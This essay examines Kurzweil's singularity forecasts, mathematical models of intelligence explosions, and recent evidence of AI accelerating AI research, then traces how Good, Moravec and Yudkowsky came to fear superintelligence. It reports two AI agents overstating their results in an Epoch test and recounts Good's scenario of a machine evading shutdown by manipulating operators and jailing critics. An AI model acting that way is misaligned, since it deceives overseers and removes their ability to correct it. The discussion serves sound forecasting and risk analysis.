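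The 2024 book describes the historical trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. In 2001, Kurzweil had stressed that the line was not straight. A straight line means ordinary exponential growth, but his dates were so close because he had assumed double exponential growth. Going from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁶ calculations per second takes forty doublings. At one doubling every sixteen or seventeen months, $1,000 will not buy computing power equivalent to all human brains until the late 2070s.

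Even that may be optimistic. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on LessWrong, mentions careful analyses that put the doubling time at two to three years, which would move the date into the twenty-second century. The post rejects those figures as a guide to the future, arguing that Kurzweil's trend continued essentially unabated from 1900 to 2023. But a hundredfold shortfall is easy to overlook on a chart that covers about twenty powers of ten.

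Kurzweil still gave 2045 as the date, and wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the 2024 book gives no new figures for future computing power per dollar.

His wider record is mixed. In 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86%, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). But in 2012, volunteers from LessWrong checked 172 predictions he made in 1999 for the following ten years, and *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that they judged 42% true, 46% false and the rest too vague to assess. In 2020 they checked 105 of his predictions for 2019 and judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the predictions judged false in 2012 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change but too early with the date.

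### Does the long curve level off too?

The physicist Theodore Modis, who uses S-curves in forecasting, objected that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. On this view, Kurzweil's long curve is the steep part of a larger S-curve and will level off.

A century of smooth growth in computing power is only weak evidence about whether growth will continue for another twenty years, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Suppose computing power per dollar follows an S-curve that starts by doubling every sixteen months. When it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it will be only about 10% below a pure exponential, which would be hard to notice in noisy price data. Yet the pure exponential would reach the ceiling about four years after that point.

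Kurzweil disputed the usual comparison of technological growth with rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food. He argued that technology does not run out in the same way, because each generation of tools helps people make the next, and people keep finding new ideas and markets. He accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but thought this limit would not matter for a couple of centuries. He also pointed out that engineers had already replaced one computing method with another at least four times.

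Four successful changes are some evidence that a fifth will follow, but they do not establish a law. Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would take over. Instead, as *Moores law over 125 years* (2023) describes, the lead passed from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, and then to chips designed for neural networks. These are all integrated circuits, so his fifth method has lasted longer than he expected. He was right that progress would not stop when ordinary processors fell behind. But designers can tailor a chip to neural networks only once, so further gains will have to come from elsewhere.

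### Milestones and missing technologies

Kurzweil's evidence outside computing is weaker. He lists great steps in the history of life and technology and observes that the gaps between them shrink towards the present. But people remember recent events in more detail. A historian who picks one milestone from the last billion years, one from the last hundred million, one from the last ten million and so on will find acceleration whatever happened. Someone doing this in 1500 would have found history speeding up towards 1500.

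In the 2005 book, Kurzweil answered that fifteen lists by other people showed the same pattern. This clears him of picking events to suit his theory, but it does not remove the bias, since the people who compiled the lists were looking back from roughly the same date.

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* makes a related complaint, that Kurzweil cherry-picked technologies that improved exponentially and left out the many that did not. For example, the top speed of passenger transport has barely changed since jet airliners appeared some seventy years ago.

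Productivity is a better test, because it covers the whole economy. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that US productivity grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984, but by 73% between 1985 and 2019. It grew by 36% from 1990 to 2004 and by 18% from 2005 to 2019. If all technology were accelerating, productivity growth should be speeding up. Computing could still have improved as fast as Kurzweil says, since a small industry can make rapid progress without adding much to the total, but this defence gives up the claim that technology as a whole is accelerating. Kurzweil has also narrowed his wording. In 2001 he applied the law to "all of technology", whereas the introduction to his 2024 book states it as a law about information technologies such as computing.

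### From computing power to intelligence

A computer as powerful as a brain is not necessarily as intelligent. Kurzweil said so in 2001, when he called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In a talk that Edge published as *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that the software was more controversial.

Kurzweil thought the most promising way to get the software was to copy the brain. He predicted that by 2030 tiny robots would travel through its capillaries and scan it from the inside. He also suggested that engineers could train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all the world's literature. AI companies later did something close to this without needing a brain scan, and he deserves some credit for the idea.

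Software has since improved so much that computing power is a poor guide to ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives figures on the training of models at Anthropic, the AI company where Kaplan is chief science officer. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and "pretraining loss" measures how badly it does this. They then train it further by rewarding successful answers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. The index combines results from different test set-ups, so small gaps between scores may mean little, but the first three models differ by as much as 22 points.

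Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits this to rapid algorithmic progress. The 10²⁶ figure is a total, not a rate per second, and a machine with Kurzweil's estimate of one brain's power would need about 317 years to reach it.

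Better training data has also helped. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tried, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. They tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the proportions may differ for the largest systems. A chart of calculations per dollar doesn't show either gain.

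This rapid algorithmic progress is broadly consistent with Kurzweil's model, because he counted better algorithms as part of W, his variable for knowledge. But it undermines his method of dating events by the price of hardware, since AI has advanced faster than most experts expected even though computing per dollar is a hundredth of what he projected.

### How recent forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts about AI against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen months.

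Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026.

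Todd's explanation of some of his errors supports Kurzweil. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also overlooked that on an exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Kurzweil had been warning about this kind of mistake since 2001.

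Still, forecasts can overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over programming and then becoming superintelligent within a single year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected.

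Kurzweil's 2029 forecast now looks much better than it did in 2005, when many critics called his timeline too optimistic. At 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. He may still be wrong, because he has said that AI will be able to do everything any human can do, which presumably includes physical work. Even if he is right about 2029, that would be weak evidence for his 2045 forecast. He expects millions of channels to connect people's brains to computers by then, and eighteen months of test scores in mathematics and programming have little bearing on whether surgeons will be able to make those connections.

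## Whether machines that improve machines would produce runaway growth

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, whereas Kurzweil extended his smooth growth curve unchanged past the date when he expected such machines. Who is right depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. A machine twice as good at research could make an equally hard improvement in half the time, but an improvement four times as hard as the last would take it twice as long.

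### Growth below, at and above the threshold

Economists often describe this kind of feedback with the equation

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is the machines' capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly that rate depends on the machines' current capability.

If r is 0, better machines do not speed up research, and capability rises in a straight line. If r is between 0 and 1, capability rises faster than a straight line, but the percentage growth rate falls over time. If r is exactly 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call "blow-up".

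The simplest example of blow-up has r = 2 and k = 1, with capability starting at 1. In that case 1/A falls steadily by one for each unit of time, so 1/A = 1 − t, and

A = 1/(1 − t)

| Time | Capability if r = ½ | Capability if r = 1 | Capability if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | none |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | none |

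The last column has no values from t = 1 onwards because the formula divides by zero at t = 1. An r only slightly above 1 delays the blow-up but doesn't prevent it. If r is 1.01, for example, the blow-up happens at t = 100.

Real data can fit a curve for a very long time even if the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to one to two thousand years of world population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

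The forecast failed because the feedback it relied on stopped. For most of history, more people made more inventions, and those inventions fed more people. But population growth has slowed since the late 1960s, as people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. Technology kept improving, but it no longer increased the number of inventors as quickly.

AI could restore that link, because better software lets the same computers run more artificial researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how this works in a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

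dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed and β is above zero, the exponent on A is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

Now suppose that A is the efficiency of AI software and that AI programs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of programs the computers can run, so L = C·A. The equation becomes

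dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent r is therefore 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Growth then runs away, because the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it.

Ord points out that this is strictly a model of an explosion in AI labour, in which the programs become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because the programs could also work on improving their intelligence.

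### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, published a simple model of runaway growth in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, thanks to human engineers. Solomonoff supposed that AI programs took over this work while running on the computers they were improving. Each time the computers doubled in speed, the programs would think twice as fast and make the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling took two years, the whole infinite series would take four:

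2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

The model assumes that the programs only have to think to produce faster computers. In practice, factories also have to build each new generation of chips. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, however fast the programs are. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, so the computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. From then on, every doubling takes three months. At four years, when the speed becomes infinite in Solomonoff's series, the computers are only 32 times as fast as at the start.

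The three-month limit keeps speed from becoming infinite, but at four doublings a year, speed still grows sixteenfold annually, far faster than at any time in the history of computing. After ten years the computers are about 537 million times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times if human engineers had kept to one doubling every two years.

### What Ord proved about generation time

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, generalised this point. The equation dA/dt = k·A^r treats improvement as continuous, as if a machine became slightly better at research every instant and used the gain at once. But AI systems improve in steps. A company trains a system, uses it in research, and trains its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", a term he borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

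Suppose that generation n takes a time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ to capability. Ord proved that capability reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions both hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never pass that total plus its starting value. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

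For example, suppose that each generation takes one year and adds the square of the current capability, the discrete version of r = 2. Starting from 1, capability goes

1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, …

and passes three million in the fifth year. In the continuous version, capability is infinite after one year, when the discrete version has only reached 2. Like Kurzweil's double exponential, the sequence keeps growing faster but is finite in every year, in this case because the generations never get shorter.

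Shrinking generation times do not guarantee a singularity. If they shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum grows slowly but without limit, whereas if they shrink as 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite. When Hans Moravec reworked Solomonoff's model in 1999, he found that machines would reach a singularity if their speed rose with the square of the generation number, but not if it rose linearly.

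Two of Ord's examples show that a vertical asymptote has little to do with speed. In the first, successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓, … years, and each multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. Starting from 1, capability reaches a number with 620 digits after about two years and one month, yet the curve never reaches an asymptote. In the second, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. This curve reaches an asymptote after about a hundred years, but after fifty years capability has risen by only about 69. For the risk of losing control of AI, the first few generations matter much more than whether the curve eventually becomes vertical.

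Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this soon stops helping if nobody improves the underlying model. Designing a better way to train the model takes months, and a new method of making chips may take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up as AI took over more of the research, then settle into a new, much faster exponential before levelling off at some limit.

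Growth of this sort could still be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

### Why an observer could not be sure

Suppose that some measure of AI capability rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, capability stays finite at every date, even though the early figures look like the start of blow-up. Blow-up depends on the whole curve, so Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm it nor rule it out unless one already knows the form of the equation.

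Li and colleagues studied a version of the model in which useful ideas arrive at random, each multiplying capability. The condition for blow-up stayed the same, but the model gave a range of possible dates instead of a single one. Even a forecaster who knew all the parameters would not become more precise, relative to the time remaining, as the date approached. An uncertainty of several months when a year remained would shrink only to several days when twelve days remained. Li and colleagues also found that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents blow-up in their model, which agrees with Ord's result.

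Whether progress appears to run away also depends on how it is measured. A machine that makes one mistake in every hundred tasks is 99% reliable, and one that makes one in a thousand is 99.9% reliable. As reliability approaches 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, even though the machine's abilities remain finite. Ord warns of a similar problem with a popular measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The measure estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they would take a person. It could become infinite for a system that never failed at routine computer work but still lacked creativity.

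### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, turned Good's remarks into an argument with explicit premises:

1. There will be AI at the human level before long.
2. If there is AI at the human level, there will be AI above the human level soon after.
3. If there is AI above the human level, there will be AI far above it soon after.
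4. Therefore, there will be AI far above the human level before too long.

By "far above" he meant at least as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualified each line with "absent defeaters", meaning provided that nothing stops the work, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest. "Before long" meant within centuries, and "soon after" meant within decades.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that people would probably build human-level AI by a method they could extend, such as by using more computing power or a better learning algorithm. The premise would have less support if they used a method they could not extend, such as copying a human brain exactly without understanding it.

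The third premise relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the idea that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gains halve each time instead, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers thought that small differences in ability could have large effects on design, and pointed out that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer while most people of his time invented nothing comparable. But Turing built on the work of other mathematicians, and many equally clever people have had no comparable success, which makes the comparison less convincing.

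Chalmers's argument also allows decades for each of the last two steps. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect people to have time to notice and correct mistakes. The case for a fast takeoff also needs estimates of how quickly the returns to research shrink.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenged those returns in a 2024 paper. One of his objections was that good ideas become harder to find. He cited economists who had calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Machines would presumably face the same problem, because they would also make the easiest improvements first.

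However, the chip industry kept up its exponential progress by hiring more researchers. In Jones's model, rising difficulty stops runaway growth only if it outpaces the growth in research labour, and AI labour could grow much faster than any company can hire people. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero, which believers in an explosion usually accept, but it doesn't show whether β is larger than λ.

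He also argued that the slowest part of research limits progress. If AI does 90% of the work instantly but people must do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research becomes ten times faster and can go no faster until AI takes over some of that 10%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency gains let the same computers do more of the work that AI can already do, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If every kind of task is necessary, efficiency gains alone must eventually stall.

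Even complete automation would leave bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers themselves. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) objects, much as Max More does, that even fast minds must wait for experiments. In Luuk's simulations, an agent searched for improvements by testing hypotheses. Greater intelligence helped it choose which to test but did not shorten the tests. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 9 units of time when tests were quick, as in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. The result follows largely from the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test, but in computing a cleverer researcher can often design a smaller experiment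 that answers the same question. Luuk accepts that bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital.

Thorstad's other main complaint was that the evidence was too weak for such a strong claim. Advocates of an intelligence explosion predicted that growth would accelerate over a huge range of intelligence, but they relied mostly on short trends and intuition. He added that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in fields such as chess.

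Whether those gains are linear depends on the scale. Ord explains that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in that measure. This weakens Thorstad's example but does not help the other side much, since nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence. Thorstad's demand for better evidence was fair in 2024, and researchers have since tried to meet it.

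### Estimates of the returns to software research

An intelligence explosion that relied on new chip factories would probably take years. Researchers at the non-profit Forethought therefore asked whether better software could cause one without more computers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case that it could in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

One thought experiment begins with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two copies. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two copies need three months to write the next six papers, and the four copies that follow need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If each doubling instead takes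 only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1½ months, a little over 1 month and so on, and infinitely many of them would take a total of eight months.

The threshold is a factor of two, because each doubling in efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. Forethought expresses this as the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. Growth accelerates if that number, which is λ divided by β in Jones's model, is above 1.

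Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared software progress with the growing number of researchers in each field. Its work was used to estimate how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For image recognition, the best estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling of efficiency would take about 82% as long as the one before. If the first took a month, the whole series would end in about five and a half months. At 0.8, each doubling would take about 19% longer than the last, and there would be no runaway growth. Best estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

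A recent estimate that Li and colleagues use for illustration is almost the same, about 1.39. If software efficiency initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months, their equation makes it infinite in less than seventeen months. But that estimate sets λ at 1.4, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, whereas duplicated work should make progress less than double.

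These figures imply a real chance of runaway growth, but they are not strong evidence for it. The image-recognition estimate measures how efficiently developers could train a system, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends on how efficiently they can run one. The estimate also counts researchers without allowing for changes in their ability. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the persistent disagreement between experts to flawed data and models. All the figures come from human research over a modest range of progress, so they may not apply to machines far beyond that range.

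By Forethought's figures, progress can also be very fast without an explosion. If the number is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next ones take 41 days, 55 days, 74 days and so on. Software would become about thirty times better in just under a year. Forethought compares this to the current yearly improvement of the best AI systems from software, hardware and spending combined.

A further obstacle is that a new system can take months to train. Forethought replies that better software has repeatedly made training cheaper, so companies could use these gains to train each generation faster. But Forethought notes in the same article that developers prefer to use them to build more capable systems. If they continue to do so, generation times will stay long, and by Ord's theorem there will be no asymptote.

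### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Automated AI research needs computers both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. If software improves while the hardware stays the same, a company gets more thinking from its computers but can't run more full-sized experiments. Whether this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the elasticity of substitution, a standard economic measure of how readily a business replaces one input with another when prices change. If the elasticity between computing power and research labour is above 1, better-chosen experiments can make up for a shortage of computing power, and an explosion is possible whenever λ is larger than β. If it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many artificial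 researchers there are, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as research advanced. A fixed number of human researchers could then have caused one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

One study used figures on wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee. The study estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that computing and staff are good substitutes.

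But testing a system of the latest size takes more computing power each year, so the cost of one such test had risen faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at the latest scale instead of raw computing power, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thought without extra experiments produces no progress.

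One method therefore leaves room for a software explosion, and the other nearly rules it out. The data are too limited to show which is right, because there were only 27 observations and the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing power as training. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of the largest experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. Much also depends on what researchers can learn about large systems from small experiments, which the companies know better than outsiders do.

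### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and contributed nothing to the rest, the same work would have taken 74% of the time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because some of the work Claude led might not otherwise have been done. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, which is another reason for caution.

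OpenAI reported that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person in its research organisation worked. Li and colleagues warn that such figures measure activity and are weak evidence of how much useful research the agents produce.

METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80%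 of the extra speed by October 2026. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

The best public evidence so far that the feedback loop is real concerns research at Anthropic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. By early November the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling in the pace of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing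 returns that would prevent further acceleration.

A single increase in the speed of AI research does not establish runaway growth. AI could double the pace of research once by taking over the programming, then add little until it can do the remaining tasks. To distinguish this from runaway growth, researchers would need to see whether each further improvement in AI speeds up research again, and how quickly.

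A test by Epoch AI suggests that inventing new training techniques may remain a task for human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked AI agents to invent a technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

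The test covered one technique, and both companies have since released stronger models. Its result is also compatible with METR's finding, because much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing what goes wrong, which AI can speed up without having the original idea. Choosing what to do next falls somewhere between this work and having the original idea, and AI has been getting better at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment at difficult points in real research projects, in which Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

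METR's report strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group's most bullish member had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group defines this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed the work. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

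Some of their methods assume no further feedback. They calculate that if Anthropic's recent rate of progress continues in a straight line, the superhuman researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2027. If they instead extend a trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work, they get mid-2028. Their forecast could therefore be right even without runaway growth.

They could also be wrong about the dates. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer from METR, and they have not settled why it failed. In July the group still judged that progress was behind *AI 2027*, but four months later it calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of that scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but this large change of view rests mainly on one report about one company. What would follow the superhuman researcher is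 even less certain. A simple model by Davidson predicts superintelligence about a year later, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

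## How enthusiasts for the singularity came to fear it

Several of the people who did most to spread the fear of superintelligence had once been eager to build it. They still believed it would come, probably soon, but they had lost confidence in what it would do or in anyone's ability to control it.

### Good's second thoughts

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He had already seen machines help to win a war, when early computers helped him and his colleagues break German codes. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat connects this experience to Good's view, suggesting that he hoped cleverer machines would rescue people again during the Cold War.

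At first Good (1962) was optimistic even about rival machines. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, but if America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the machines would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join together.

By 1970 Good was warier. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a passage in which Good explained why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, turn the public against its critics, and have the critics imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians, and he hoped that experts would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Yet in 1982 he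 was still willing to consider building the machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of ethics, even though its answers would be worthless if its own ethics were bad.

Good reversed his view in 1998, when he received an award for computer pioneers and wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. According to Barrat, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his 1965 sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

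Barrat is the only source for this. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* confirms the award but does not include the passage. Barrat was writing a book about the dangers of AI, so the find suited his purpose. But Pendleton had already told him, before she found the document, that Good had changed his mind, which makes the story more believable.

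Good's change of mind was smaller than it sounds. He had named extermination as a possible outcome forty years earlier, so he was only revising how likely he thought it was. The one reason he gave, competition between countries, explains why people would fail to stop the machines but not why the machines would kill them.

### Moravec's children

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose estimates of computing power Vinge had used, expected machines to replace people and did not mind. In a passage from his 1988 book *Mind Children* that Muehlhauser quotes, he conceded that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but thought people had very little choice about building them. He reasoned that sooner or later a deadly virus would evolve, an asteroid would strike or the sun would expand, and that only a large, diverse and capable culture could hope to survive such things indefinitely.

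This is a poor reason to hurry. The sun will not expand for billions of years, and an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in a hundred million years. Of Moravec's examples, the virus is the most likely to arrive this century, and people might be able to deal with it without help from a superintelligence.

Moravec also had an unusual idea of survival. He regarded the machines as humanity's children, who would inherit its culture and carry it further than people could, so the end of biological humans would resemble one generation giving way to the next. His optimism makes sense only if the machines can enjoy what they inherit. In 1970, Good had considered the possibility that machines cannot be conscious, in which case their society might carry on in complicated ways with nobody there to take an interest in it. He gave such a "zombie world" a value of zero, which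 he still thought better than a society where most people lived in misery.

### Why Yudkowsky was in a hurry

Eliezer Yudkowsky came across the singularity as a teenager, in a library copy of a book by Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list post, he recalled deciding at once that Vinge was right and knowing that he would devote his life to the idea. Within months he had published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it to a mailing list along with an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996).

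In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that a superintelligence would do what was right, which might not be kind. He expected a machine that kept rewriting itself to drop any arbitrary goal its programmers had given it, because no deeper reason supported that goal. He thought moral questions were questions of truth, and that truths would survive the rewriting better than lies. But he admitted that he had no idea what the ultimate good was, and that it might involve breaking up humanity for spare atoms.

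Ten years later, he looked back on these beliefs in a series of autobiographical posts. In one of them, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he described what he had believed between 1997 and 2000. It amounts to this argument:

1. If anything is truly right, a superintelligence will discover what it is.
2. A superintelligence will do whatever it discovers to be right.
3. If nothing is truly right, no outcome is better or worse than any other.
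4. Therefore, if there is any right thing to do, it is to build a superintelligence.

Anyone who accepts this has no reason to delay and nothing to fear except being wrong about the premises.

Nick Bostrom challenged the second premise in December 1998, in an exchange that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in a reply. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and wrote that a clever enough mind might recognise what was good without necessarily acting on it. Yudkowsky, who was nineteen, had already conceded that there would be "a REAL problem" if superintelligences were not bound by morality, but he saw no way to find out whether they would be except by trying.

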